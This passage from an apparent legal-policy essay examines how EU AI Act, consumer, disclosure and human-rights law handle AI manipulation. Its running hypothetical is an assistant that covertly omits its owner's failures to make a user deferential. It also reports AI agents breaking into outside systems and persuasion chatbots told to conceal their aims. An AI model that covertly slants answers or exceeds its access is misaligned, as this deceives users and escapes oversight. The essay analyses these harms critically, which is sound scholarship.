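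Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the harm requirement in the 2021 draft, arguing that harm can build up even when no single event is serious enough to cross a threshold. They compared this with the law on violence between partners, which increasingly considers patterns of control as well as separate assaults. The final law partly addresses this criticism. The Commission, citing recital 29 of the Act's preamble, tells regulators to consider cumulative effects and notes that psychological harm may accumulate before anyone notices it.

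Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, still doubts that the Act will prevent harm from months or years of manipulative conversation, since each exchange may seem insignificant. His main concern is therapy chatbots that worsen a user's mental health, which the Act at least recognises as harm. The assistant is a harder case because its answers together convey a principle rather than cause an illness.

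As an alternative to harm tests, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention Canada's federal privacy law, which lets companies use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. A manipulation law could similarly ask whether a reasonable person would accept an assistant that kept quiet about its owner's failures. Most people presumably would not, and nobody would need to show that the woman was worse off.

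Causation is another difficulty. The Commission asks whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it. It excludes harm from outside causes that the provider could neither foresee nor control, such as trouble in the user's private life. The woman also reads the news and talks to her neighbours, and the owner could say that either changed her mind. A comparison with similar people who used a different assistant might settle the matter. The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion on causation, but it does not say in whose favour.

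### What counts as lawful persuasion

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions but is open about the system's aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and helps them evaluate it. A company may lawfully analyse customers' emotions with their knowledge to serve them better, but it manipulates them if it secretly reads their emotions and offers them expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it.

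By this standard, the assistant does not practise lawful persuasion, because although its facts are accurate, it conceals its slant and leaves out information the woman needs. That does not make it illegal, because the Act also permits manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Users may feel some stress, but the health benefit outweighs it. Susser and colleagues would object that these people no longer understand why they act as they do. The ban does not cover that kind of harm, so any remedy would have to come from other laws.

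### People whom the Act treats as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic circumstances, such as extreme poverty. A breach also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. But a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because these vulnerabilities already limit that ability. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges, and advertisements for predatory loans that target people in poor neighbourhoods. Loneliness does not count as one of these vulnerabilities because anyone can be lonely, but a system that exploits it may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

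Nothing in the assistant example suggests that the woman belongs to one of these groups, but her children do. The Commission warns that exploitative systems may help shape children's values in harmful ways, and says that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. If her twelve-year-old had used the assistant for a year instead, a regulator would have a somewhat better case, but would still have to show that the assistant exploited the child's age and identify a significant harm.

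### Does the ban protect values?

Franklin and colleagues criticised the Parliament's 2023 text for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences, and the final law has the same limitation. They argued that the two are hard to separate, because a system that learns what people like changes what it shows them, which changes what they do and, in turn, what they like. Such a system may therefore distort a preference now and cause harmful behaviour only much later. They proposed that the Act also ban systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences.

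The Commission's guidelines only partly close this gap. The Commission mentions effects on values and opinions in its definition of subliminal techniques, and effects on opinions and beliefs in its explanation of appreciable impairment. The Future of Privacy Forum takes the definition to mean that the ban covers techniques that influence people's values as well as their decisions, and worries that such a subjective criterion will be difficult to apply. This probably overstates the definition. A subliminal technique must still be capable of influencing behaviour, and the effect on values is one of the things the person may be unaware of. The guidelines are also non-binding, so they can't change the Act itself, which refers only to behaviour and decisions.

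A delay before harm appears is by itself less of a problem than Franklin and colleagues feared. According to the Commission, the timing does not matter as long as the harm is reasonably likely. Suppose a chatbot teaches its users to value thinness over health. They may not fall ill for two years, but a doctor could predict today that some of them probably will, and a regulator could act on that prediction.

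Now suppose the chatbot teaches them to value deference to its owner. Whether this harms them depends on what the owner later asks of them. The owner might make only reasonable requests for ten years, then ask for something they would once have refused. The gap is therefore widest for values that make people easier to exploit without harming them directly, which are the values someone seeking power would most want to instil.

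Extending Article 5 to cover distorted preferences would help, but courts would then have to distinguish a distorted preference from an honest change of mind, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do this. Companies could be fined up to 7% of their turnover on the basis of that judgment. A rule about preferences would be more likely to work if it covered a few specific practices.

### Enforcement so far

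No investigation, complaint or ruling under Article 5(1)(a) seems to have become public by early December 2026. This is unsurprising because the rules on enforcement did not apply for the ban's first 18 months. In its first annual review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission reported that member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them and that there was too little practical experience to judge how well the bans worked.

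For this review, the Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents from an international database, covering January 2024 to May 2025. It analyzed about 30% of them more closely, and about two thirds of those either fell under one of the bans in Article 5 or seemed serious enough to consider a new ban. It concluded that the existing bans cover the most harmful dark patterns (interfaces designed to trick or pressure people) and may also cover the most harmful AI companions.

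The woman in the example will not complain, but under the Act anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes an online tool for reporting providers. The Act's first enforcement test concerns hacking rather than manipulation. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that broke into outside organisations' systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that the bans on manipulation might have little practical effect. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether they were right.

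### A more precise ban

The Commission's review also found that Article 5(1)(a) does not cover AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. These tools can do great harm, but they do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. The EU has since banned them separately, effective 2 December 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the new provisions.

The EU's rules also prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so without significant modification and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce such material.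 Edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of the sexual activity do not count. The maximum fine is the same as for manipulation.

This rule is much easier to apply than the ban on manipulation. An inspector can test a system's safeguards by asking it for a prohibited image of a colleague who has consented to the test. People will dispute which safeguards are adequate, but nobody has to prove that the system impaired someone's judgement, changed a decision and thereby caused significant harm.

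Manipulation is harder to define this precisely, because any one of the assistant's answers may look fair. But a law could still be based on a reproducible outcome. It might forbid assistants to favour their owners systematically, and hold a provider responsible if the slant recurs across many conversations and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector could ask the assistant about its owner's record a few thousand times, in different words, and count how many of the 60 good decisions and the 40 bad ones it mentions. Such a rule would cover only a small part of value manipulation, and an owner could evade it by slanting answers in favour of a political ally instead. But it would apply to the assistant in the example, and nobody would have to prove that the woman had been harmed.

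## Consumer law and the duty to disclose

The AI Act's ban doesn't protect the woman in the assistant example, mainly because nobody can point to a significant harm. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so a regulator can act against a shop that misleads customers even if each loses only a few euros. But consumer law protects people as buyers, so it covers manipulation only when it affects a purchase or something close to one. Disclosure rules aren't limited to purchases. They leave a company free to influence people, but give those people information that may help them resist.

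### The average consumer

The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling. Practices on its blacklist are always unfair. For other practices, a regulator must generally show that the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. A transactional decision is one about buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product, or about using a contractual right. The AI Act's test of material distortion closely follows the directive's test but covers decisions of any kind.

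The law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, so a court can apply the standard without surveying anyone. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that this consumer may still have cognitive biases. If a practice foreseeably affects a group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, courts consider an average member of that group instead.

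The assistant's owner could argue that a circumspect person expects a company's product to speak well of the company, just as she expects a car dealer to praise his cars. A regulator could reply that people treat an assistant that explains their medical tests as an adviser, and that even a circumspect person couldn't tell which of the owner's 40 bad decisions it had left out. The regulator's argument seems stronger.

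The directive also fits the assistant's method, because it treats the omission of important information as misleading. The result is harder to bring under the directive, because the woman has made no decision about a product. She has not bought, cancelled or signed anything, and has only become more deferential to the owner on public matters. If the assistant had selected its facts to sell her a €10 subscription, the directive would probably apply, although that would be a much smaller wrong.

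A regulator could avoid this problem if the owner had advertised the assistant as impartial. The advertisement would be false, and people who chose the assistant because of it would have made a transactional decision based on a false claim. The regulator would need only the advertisement and a count of the assistant's answers. An owner can avoid this risk by making no such claim.

### Manipulative interfaces

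Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. These decisions need not involve a purchase, so a decision to skip the town meeting about the cameras could count.

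However, this law defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. An assistant that answers one person privately is probably not a platform. Article 25 also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. Article 25 therefore probably doesn't apply to the assistant, even though its wording fits the assistant better than that of any other EU rule.

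### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Commission explains that the directive predates the attention economy, personalisation and in-app purchases. The proposal keeps the directive's substance and adds rules on manipulative and addictive design, influencers, personalisation and pricing. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions on it. Companies would have a year to comply after it entered into force.

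Article 10 of the proposal would forbid manipulative interfaces for every trader that has one, including the owner of an assistant.

| | Who must comply | What the trader must not distort | Does it cover the assistant example? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 directive | Any trader | Decisions about products | Probably not, as she has bought nothing |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | Free and informed decisions | Probably not, as a private assistant is not a platform |
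| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Any trader with an online interface | Economic behaviour | Perhaps, if the slant keeps her using the assistant |

The Commission has thus extended the rule to many more companies but narrowed what it protects. Article 10 bans interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that the article covers manipulation because of its economic effect, although a regulator could argue that it forbids manipulation whatever the effect.

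Economic behaviour includes more than purchases. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that Article 3(3) counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, which writes an existing interpretation of the directive into law. If the assistant's slant emerged because training rewarded it for keeping users, its omissions would have affected the woman's decision to open the assistant again each morning, which is a transactional decision. A regulator could test this by comparing how long people keep using slanted and balanced versions.

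This protects her only indirectly, because the law would treat her extra hours with the assistant as the injury and her new principle as their cause. The case would also fail if she would have used a balanced assistant just as much, which is quite likely if the assistant is good at answering questions about her work and her children's school. An owner who wanted users' deference rather than more of their time could therefore slant the answers without breaking this rule.

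### Addictive features, vulnerable people and fines

Article 17 of the proposal deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that companies would mostly have to provide only an off switch. She also worries that they might cite the switch as a defence when a feature is manipulative. The Commission considered turning such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its own consultation, however, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in.

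An off switch is reasonable for autoplay, since anyone can see a video start, but it doesn't help against a slant the user hasn't noticed. Even if the owner added a setting called "balanced answers about us", the woman would have no reason to look for it.

The proposal would also extend the test for vulnerability in Article 5(3) beyond disability, age and credulity to any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary tiredness or loneliness might not be grave enough. Domínguez de Olazábal argues, however, that these states change how people respond to commercial pressure and that companies can infer them from behaviour.

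Other provisions restrict how companies exploit personal data. Article 12 would ban advertisements targeted by profiling that uses sensitive data, which in EU law includes political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. This is as close as the proposal comes to protecting values, but it does not cover an assistant's answers. The Commission's preferred option had included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 does not contain it.

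For AI, the most useful part of the proposal may be its blacklist of ten manipulative designs, including fake notifications and repeated requests to reconsider a choice. A company that used one could not defend itself by arguing that nobody's decision had changed. The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law. In principle, it might add assistants that systematically leave out unfavourable facts about their owners, so that regulators would not have to argue about the woman's economic behaviour. The owner would probably object that selecting facts is not interface design, and that such a large extension needs the approval of Parliament and the Council.

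An accompanying enforcement proposal would let the Commission itself investigate large cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). The AI Act's maximum fine for manipulation is slightly higher.

The DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief written before the proposal, recommended banning design that structurally subjects users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. Such a ban would come closer to covering the assistant example, since it concerns whose interests the design serves rather than what the user bought. But the owner could still say that its interest in deference was political, not commercial.

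### Chatbots that people come to depend on

Another Commission proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, addresses harm that builds up over many harmless-looking conversations. It would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises to always be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of other people.

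The KIDS Act would also bar chatbots from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The exception matters because a chatbot with no record of a child's mention of suicide could miss the danger the next day. Roeingh also notes that the relevant article doesn't expressly cover training, although training may be what makes a chatbot agreeable and easy to get attached to.

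For the woman's children, these rules would improve on the purchase test, because they cover emotional dependence even when no money is involved and would require providers to assess the risk in advance. But a child who isn't emotionally dependent on an assistant can still get a slanted picture of the assistant's owner from it. The slant doesn't require memory either, because the assistant can leave out the same failures in every conversation.

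New York and California were among the first American states to regulate companion chatbots. Since November 2025, operators in New York have had to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human. They must also have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure, and a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. By default, operators must also remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation of California's law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

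State attorneys general have also sued over ChatGPT, a general assistant. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

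If the states win, companies will have to be more careful about what they promise. That might help users of an assistant whose owner advertised it as impartial. But the injuries the states allege are severe and visible, unlike the woman's change of mind.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

New York's notices are an example of disclosure, and the EU has a similar rule for AI systems in general. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule helps people who might mistake a machine for a person, but it gives the woman no new information, because she has known from the first day that her assistant is a machine.

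*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a label makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the last week of July, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to supply facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The same instruction told it to hide its aim. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted two to six rounds.

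One group saw no label. Another saw a card saying that the chatbot was an AI, followed by a banner that stayed on the screen throughout. The last group saw the same label and also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, that it had been instructed to change their opinion, and that it would not admit this. The card quoted the relevant instructions word for word.

Support rose by practically the same amount with the AI label (13.1 points) as without it (12.6 points). Almost 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it, but they didn't need it, because 98 to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked with an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. A duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI will therefore do little to protect people who already know.

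### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the rise by about half, to 6.3 points. The estimated rise was smaller with disclosure for all 60 policies. People who saw this disclosure argued more with the chatbot in their heads, found it more manipulative and felt about five points colder towards it on a 100-point scale, but they weren't significantly angrier.

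The remaining 6.3-point effect is closer to rational persuasion than to manipulation that the disclosure failed to stop. These people knew the chatbot's goal, looked for flaws in its case and still found some of it convincing. But knowing that an argument is one-sided doesn't tell a reader what the other side is, so some of the remaining effect may come from facts that the chatbot left out.

A chatbot's operators may not want to disclose its aim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that does not require the operators' cooperation. It said that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. A school, a regulator or a phone maker could give this warning without knowing anything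 about a particular assistant.

The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined their answers to four questions about housing with their choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some got only the general warning, and others were also told which way the model would argue. In both experiments, the model argued against the person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle.

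Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5%). The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. In the Grok experiment, naming the direction of the argument made no detectable difference. This is encouraging because the assistant in the example has no announced aim, and a general warning about selective information describes its behaviour fairly well.

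The figure of one half is uncertain, though. It is an average of percentage reductions across topics and styles of argument, with more weight on the more precise estimates. Measured in points, warnings reduced the change by about 2.1 on average, a quarter of the roughly 8.4 points by which people without a warning changed. But some of those 8.4 points may only reflect the usual drift of extreme first answers towards the middle. Warnings would then have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than either fraction implies. The comparison between people with and without a warning is sound in any case.

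### Whether warnings wear off

In both experiments, people saw a warning for the first time and then had one conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made them keep the card open for at least ten seconds. A daily user of an assistant would see such a card hundreds of times a year, and would presumably stop reading it within a week or two. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect may weaken with repetition, but neither team tested this.

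Experience with cookie banners is discouraging. Domínguez de Olazábal describes how companies made the consent process for online tracking difficult to get through, and how people's frustration then became an argument for weakening privacy law. A daily warning about persuasion might cause similar frustration and lead to similar calls to weaken the law.

Showing the warning less often might help. An assistant could display it only when a question concerns its owner or a public decision in which the owner has a stake. The woman would then see it when she asked about the town's cameras but not about her medical test. Most of the assistant's useful answers would also carry no warning. No experiment has compared the two approaches, so it is unclear how much longer a rare warning would keep its effect.

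### Whether warnings reduce trust in good advice

A warning that made people distrust everything an AI told them could do more harm than the manipulation it prevented. Suppose an assistant gives someone 100 equally influential pieces of advice, 95 sound and 5 slanted. A warning that halved their influence would in effect remove 47.5 sound pieces and 2.5 slanted ones. It would be worth having only if a slanted piece did at least 19 times as much harm as a sound piece did good.

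Orchinik and Rand found no sign of such general distrust. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 2.4 points. But the survey question measured trust in AI in general. Every participant talked with a model that was trying to change their mind, so the experiments could not show whether the warning would lead people to give less weight to accurate advice. The researchers say that further work should test the warning's effect on beneficial persuasion.

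Such a test would be easy to design. Half the participants would talk with a slanted assistant and half with a balanced one, and a random half of each group would see the warning. A good warning would reduce the slanted assistant's influence much more than the balanced one's. Until someone runs this test, nobody can tell whether these warnings help people judge AI advice or only make them more resistant to all of it.

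### Who would disclose honestly

The disclosure in the British experiment was accurate because the researchers wrote both the card and the chatbot's instructions. A company would have good reason to be less frank, because people who saw the disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign that admitted its aim would therefore lose influence and goodwill to a rival that kept quiet.

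Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Their suggested model is the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which does not govern AI chatbots. It requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to include the sponsor's name and the main reasons for any targeting based on personal data.

The owner may also have no instruction to disclose. If the assistant's slant came from its training data, or from rewards for keeping users, the owner could truthfully state that it never told the assistant to promote the company. This statement might even make matters worse by reassuring the woman.

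A duty to disclose interests would avoid part of this problem. Doctors and journalists often have to declare financial ties whether or not the ties have influenced them. An assistant could similarly disclose when a question concerns its owner, and an inspector could check that it did so without knowing anyone's intentions. But the woman already knows who makes her assistant, so the notice might have as little effect as the AI label did. It would probably help more if it included something she didn't know, such as that the owner has made 100 decisions affecting the public and 40 turned out badly.

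## Cognitive liberty, freedom of thought and neurorights

Consumer law protects the woman in the assistant example as a buyer, and the AI Act protects her against significant harm. Neither gives her a right over her own mind. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several such rights, and international human rights documents have recognised one of them, freedom of thought, since 1948. If such a right covered persuasion by a chatbot, nobody would have to prove that she had bought or lost anything. But most of the recent laws in this area protect data collected by devices that record brain activity, and her assistant doesn't use one.

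### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, as does Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a binding treaty. Lawyers divide this freedom into an inner part, what a person thinks and believes, and an outer part, what she says and does as a result. A state may restrict the outer part by law, for instance to protect public safety, but may never interfere with the inner part, even in an emergency.

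*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first attempt within the United Nations to work out in detail what the right to freedom of thought contains. Ahmed Shaheed was then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert who reports to the General Assembly. He suggested that the right has four elements: nobody may force a person to reveal her thoughts, punish her for them or impermissibly alter them, and states should foster conditions in which people can think freely.

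Impermissible alteration may be coercion, modification or manipulation. Coercion uses force or threats, including threats to someone's job or schooling. Modification changes the brain directly, for instance with drugs or electrical stimulation. Manipulation works through psychological processes. The Covenant's drafters said that coercion does not include "moral or intellectual persuasion", so a chatbot that argues openly almost certainly doesn't violate freedom of thought, however many people it convinces.

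Shaheed suggests considering consent, concealment, power and harm to tell manipulation from legitimate influence. These factors fit the example better than any of the EU rules do. The woman consented to use an assistant, but not a slanted one. A reasonable person in her place would probably not notice the slant. The owner has far more power than she does and uses it to promote one account of its record and exclude others, and she cannot change this or appeal. Harm is the only factor in the owner's favour, and some scholars treat it merely as something that makes a violation worse.

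However, Shaheed drew these factors from scholars and consultations, and his report is not legally binding. One scholar told him that freedom of thought is "the only human right without any real application". At the time of his report, the Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the Covenant, had almost always decided such cases under other rights.

Its absolute protection may be part of the reason. If manipulation violated the inner part of the right, no public interest could justify it, and a government that used a manipulative advertisement to get people vaccinated would have no more of a defence than one that forced dissidents through re-education. A court that wanted to avoid this result would have to define manipulation very narrowly. The right to privacy allows exceptions, so courts can interpret it more broadly.

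### Rights designed for the brain

Ienca's *On Neurorights* (2021) traces the idea of cognitive liberty to the early 2000s. Wrye Sententia, one of its originators, defined it as the right to control one's consciousness and the electrochemical processes behind one's thoughts. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz takes it to include both the freedom to change one's mental states with neurotechnology (devices that record or alter brain activity) and the freedom to refuse.

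Nita Farahany, another legal scholar, defines cognitive liberty more broadly, as self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. She combines freedom of thought, mental privacy and control over one's mind into one right, and only freedom of thought would be absolute. Her definition could cover manipulation by an AI assistant.

*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) uses "cognitive liberty" only for the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology, and argues for three other rights alongside it. The table gives the paper's definitions of all four rights, with freedom of thought for comparison.

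| Right | What it protects against | Does it cover the assistant example? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom of thought | Forced disclosure, punishment or impermissible alteration of thoughts | Perhaps, if manipulation counts as alteration |
| Cognitive liberty | Coerced use of neurotechnology | No, though Farahany's version might |
| Mental privacy | Illegitimate access to information recorded from the brain | No |
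| Mental integrity | Unauthorised and harmful manipulation of neural signals | No |
| Psychological continuity | Changes by others, without consent, to the neural functioning behind a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices | Unclear |

Under this definition, an action threatens mental integrity only if it directly accesses and manipulates a person's neural signals, is done without their informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. One example is a hacker taking over a disabled person's brain-controlled wheelchair. The assistant does not directly access and manipulate neural signals, and it does not cause physical or psychological harm.

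Of the neurorights, the right to psychological continuity comes closest to protecting values, and it can be violated without harm. Ienca and Andorno developed it partly because of patients with electrodes implanted deep in their brains. In one study, more than half of such patients said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the operation. A hacker who changed a patient's emotions through the implant might leave her healthy but would still violate this right.

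Ienca and Andorno also apply the right to psychological continuity to advertisers who test subliminal images lasting under 30 milliseconds. This example fits poorly with the rest of their account, because the images reach the brain through the eyes rather than by direct intervention on neurons. If such images can violate the right, it is hard to see why written text never could.

The best-known campaign for new rights is the Neurorights Initiative, led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste. *Novel Neurorights* (Bublitz, 2022) lists its five proposals: rights to personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias. The right to free will would protect people's decisions from "unknown manipulation from external neurotechnologies". That wording doesn't seem to cover an AI assistant that manipulates a user without their knowledge,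 because the assistant isn't a neurotechnology.

### An argument for covering chatbots

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas has defended a right over the mind that doesn't depend on devices. Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), argues that people have a right against interference with their minds much like the one they have against interference with their bodies. An argument that this right covers some persuasion by chatbots would go as follows:

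1. People have a right against significant interference with their minds without their consent.
2. An influence can interfere with a mind in this sense if it works through a process that is insensitive to the reasons for and against the change it causes.
3. An influence that reaches someone through ordinary sight or hearing can work through such a process.
4. Some chatbots significantly change their users' minds through such a process, without consent.
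5. Those chatbots therefore violate the right.

Douglas supports the first premise with cases and the idea that people own themselves, and so own their minds. In one case, someone secretly puts a mood-boosting drug in your coffee. You feel less gloomy, and over the following days you develop a passion for model trains. You may be better off, but the person has still wronged you.

Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* replies to Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel, who object that more familiar wrongs already explain such cases. Here, for instance, one could say that the wrong was drugging your body. But Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Minding rights* that stimulating your brain through the scalp could severely affect your mind while barely affecting your body. A right over the body alone would give little protection against that, so the first premise seems sound.

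The second premise explains why drugging people is wrong while arguing with them isn't. It resembles the view that a change of values is legitimate if it responds to reasons. But the premise could easily rule out too much. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, and concludes that this right protects people even from advertisements and nudges that give no reasons. By that standard, most perfume advertisements violate people's rights. This may be defensible as a moral ideal, but no court could enforce it. Douglas holds only that some influences that give no reasons violate the right.

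### Whether words can do what an electrode does

The third premise is the most disputed. Ienca and Andorno describe an experiment in which researchers used a magnetic field to temporarily suppress activity in one region of people's brains. These people then responded more positively to criticism of their country than others did. If a chatbot caused the same change in the same number of people, it is not obvious that this would wrong them in the same way.

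Reading a sentence changes the brain too, so the magnet's effect on the brain isn't enough reason to treat the two cases differently. A better reason is that people have more control over how they respond to words. Someone who hears an argument can doubt it, answer it or close the app. Ienca and Andorno begin their paper with Milton's *Comus*, in which a sorcerer holds a young woman in an enchanted chair and tries to talk her into a life of pleasure. She can't leave, but she is still free to disagree, and she rejects his arguments and tells him that he cannot touch the freedom of her mind.

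However, people don't always have this control over what they see and hear. If subliminal images work at all, viewers can't question them because they don't notice them. Douglas's other example is loot boxes, the random prizes in some computer games, which can condition players even though they see every box they open. Conversely, someone who knows he has taken a mood-altering drug can discount his own optimism, even though the drug doesn't act through the senses. Whether an influence passes through the senses is therefore only a rough guide to how much control the person has. The third premise is true at least of subliminal images and conditioning.

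European human rights law already accepts something similar. The European Court of Human Rights treats mental integrity as part of the right to private life, and it has considered school bullying, which is often purely verbal, under this right. EU experts have interpreted the equivalent right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as covering loud noise and brainwashing. However, the woman is content, unlike victims of bullying and noise, who suffer.

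An assistant that praised its user whenever she agreed with its owner would probably fall under the third premise, because it would condition her much as a loot box does. But the assistant in the example changes her mind by giving her reasons, and never flatters her.

### The process that changed the woman's mind

Whether the fourth premise applies to the woman depends on where the process begins. If the process includes only what happens in her head, it responds to reasons quite well, because she drew a sensible conclusion from the decisions she saw.

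But suppose the process also includes the assistant's choice of what to tell her. If only 35 of the owner's 100 decisions had turned out well, rather than 60, the assistant could still have mentioned 30 good ones and 2 bad ones. She would have seen the same success rate and adopted the same principle. So the process as a whole is insensitive to the owner's actual record, which ought to decide the matter.

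Including the assistant's choice seems fairer, because she relied on the assistant to find the facts. But a defence lawyer also gives much the same speech whether or not the client is guilty. Jurors know that the lawyer is taking a side, and they hear from the prosecutor as well. One could therefore require that the influencer conceal the selection. This would exclude the lawyer and include the assistant, but it would also include a newspaper that falsely claimed to be neutral, and few people would want a human right to forbid such a newspaper.

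The change must also be significant. Douglas, in a short piece about his book, suggests that the wrong may depend on how important the altered mental state is. A state may be important because many others depend on it, or because the person identifies with it. The woman's new principle is important in the first way, since it will affect what she thinks about her town's cameras and about every later decision the owner makes, and probably in the second. This test has an advantage over the AI Act's, which depends on the harm a change of mind is likely to cause. Douglas is unsure whether side effects such as the passion for model trains also count.

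How many chatbots fit the fourth premise is an empirical question. Shaheed cites five experiments in the United States and India in which researchers changed the order of search results and shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. By contrast, Velez and colleagues tested eight weeks of hidden arguments and found that they barely moved attitudes. A change that small would hardly be a significant interference with any one person. An individual right, like the AI Act's harm requirement, is therefore poorly suited to tiny effects on millions of people.

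### What legislatures and courts have protected

In 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislation that gives special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

The Supreme Court of Chile applied this amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The headset recorded his brain's electrical activity, and Emotiv stored the recordings on its own servers and reserved the right to use anonymised data for research. The court found that Emotiv had violated his rights to mental integrity and privacy, ordered the company to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to assess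 the device.

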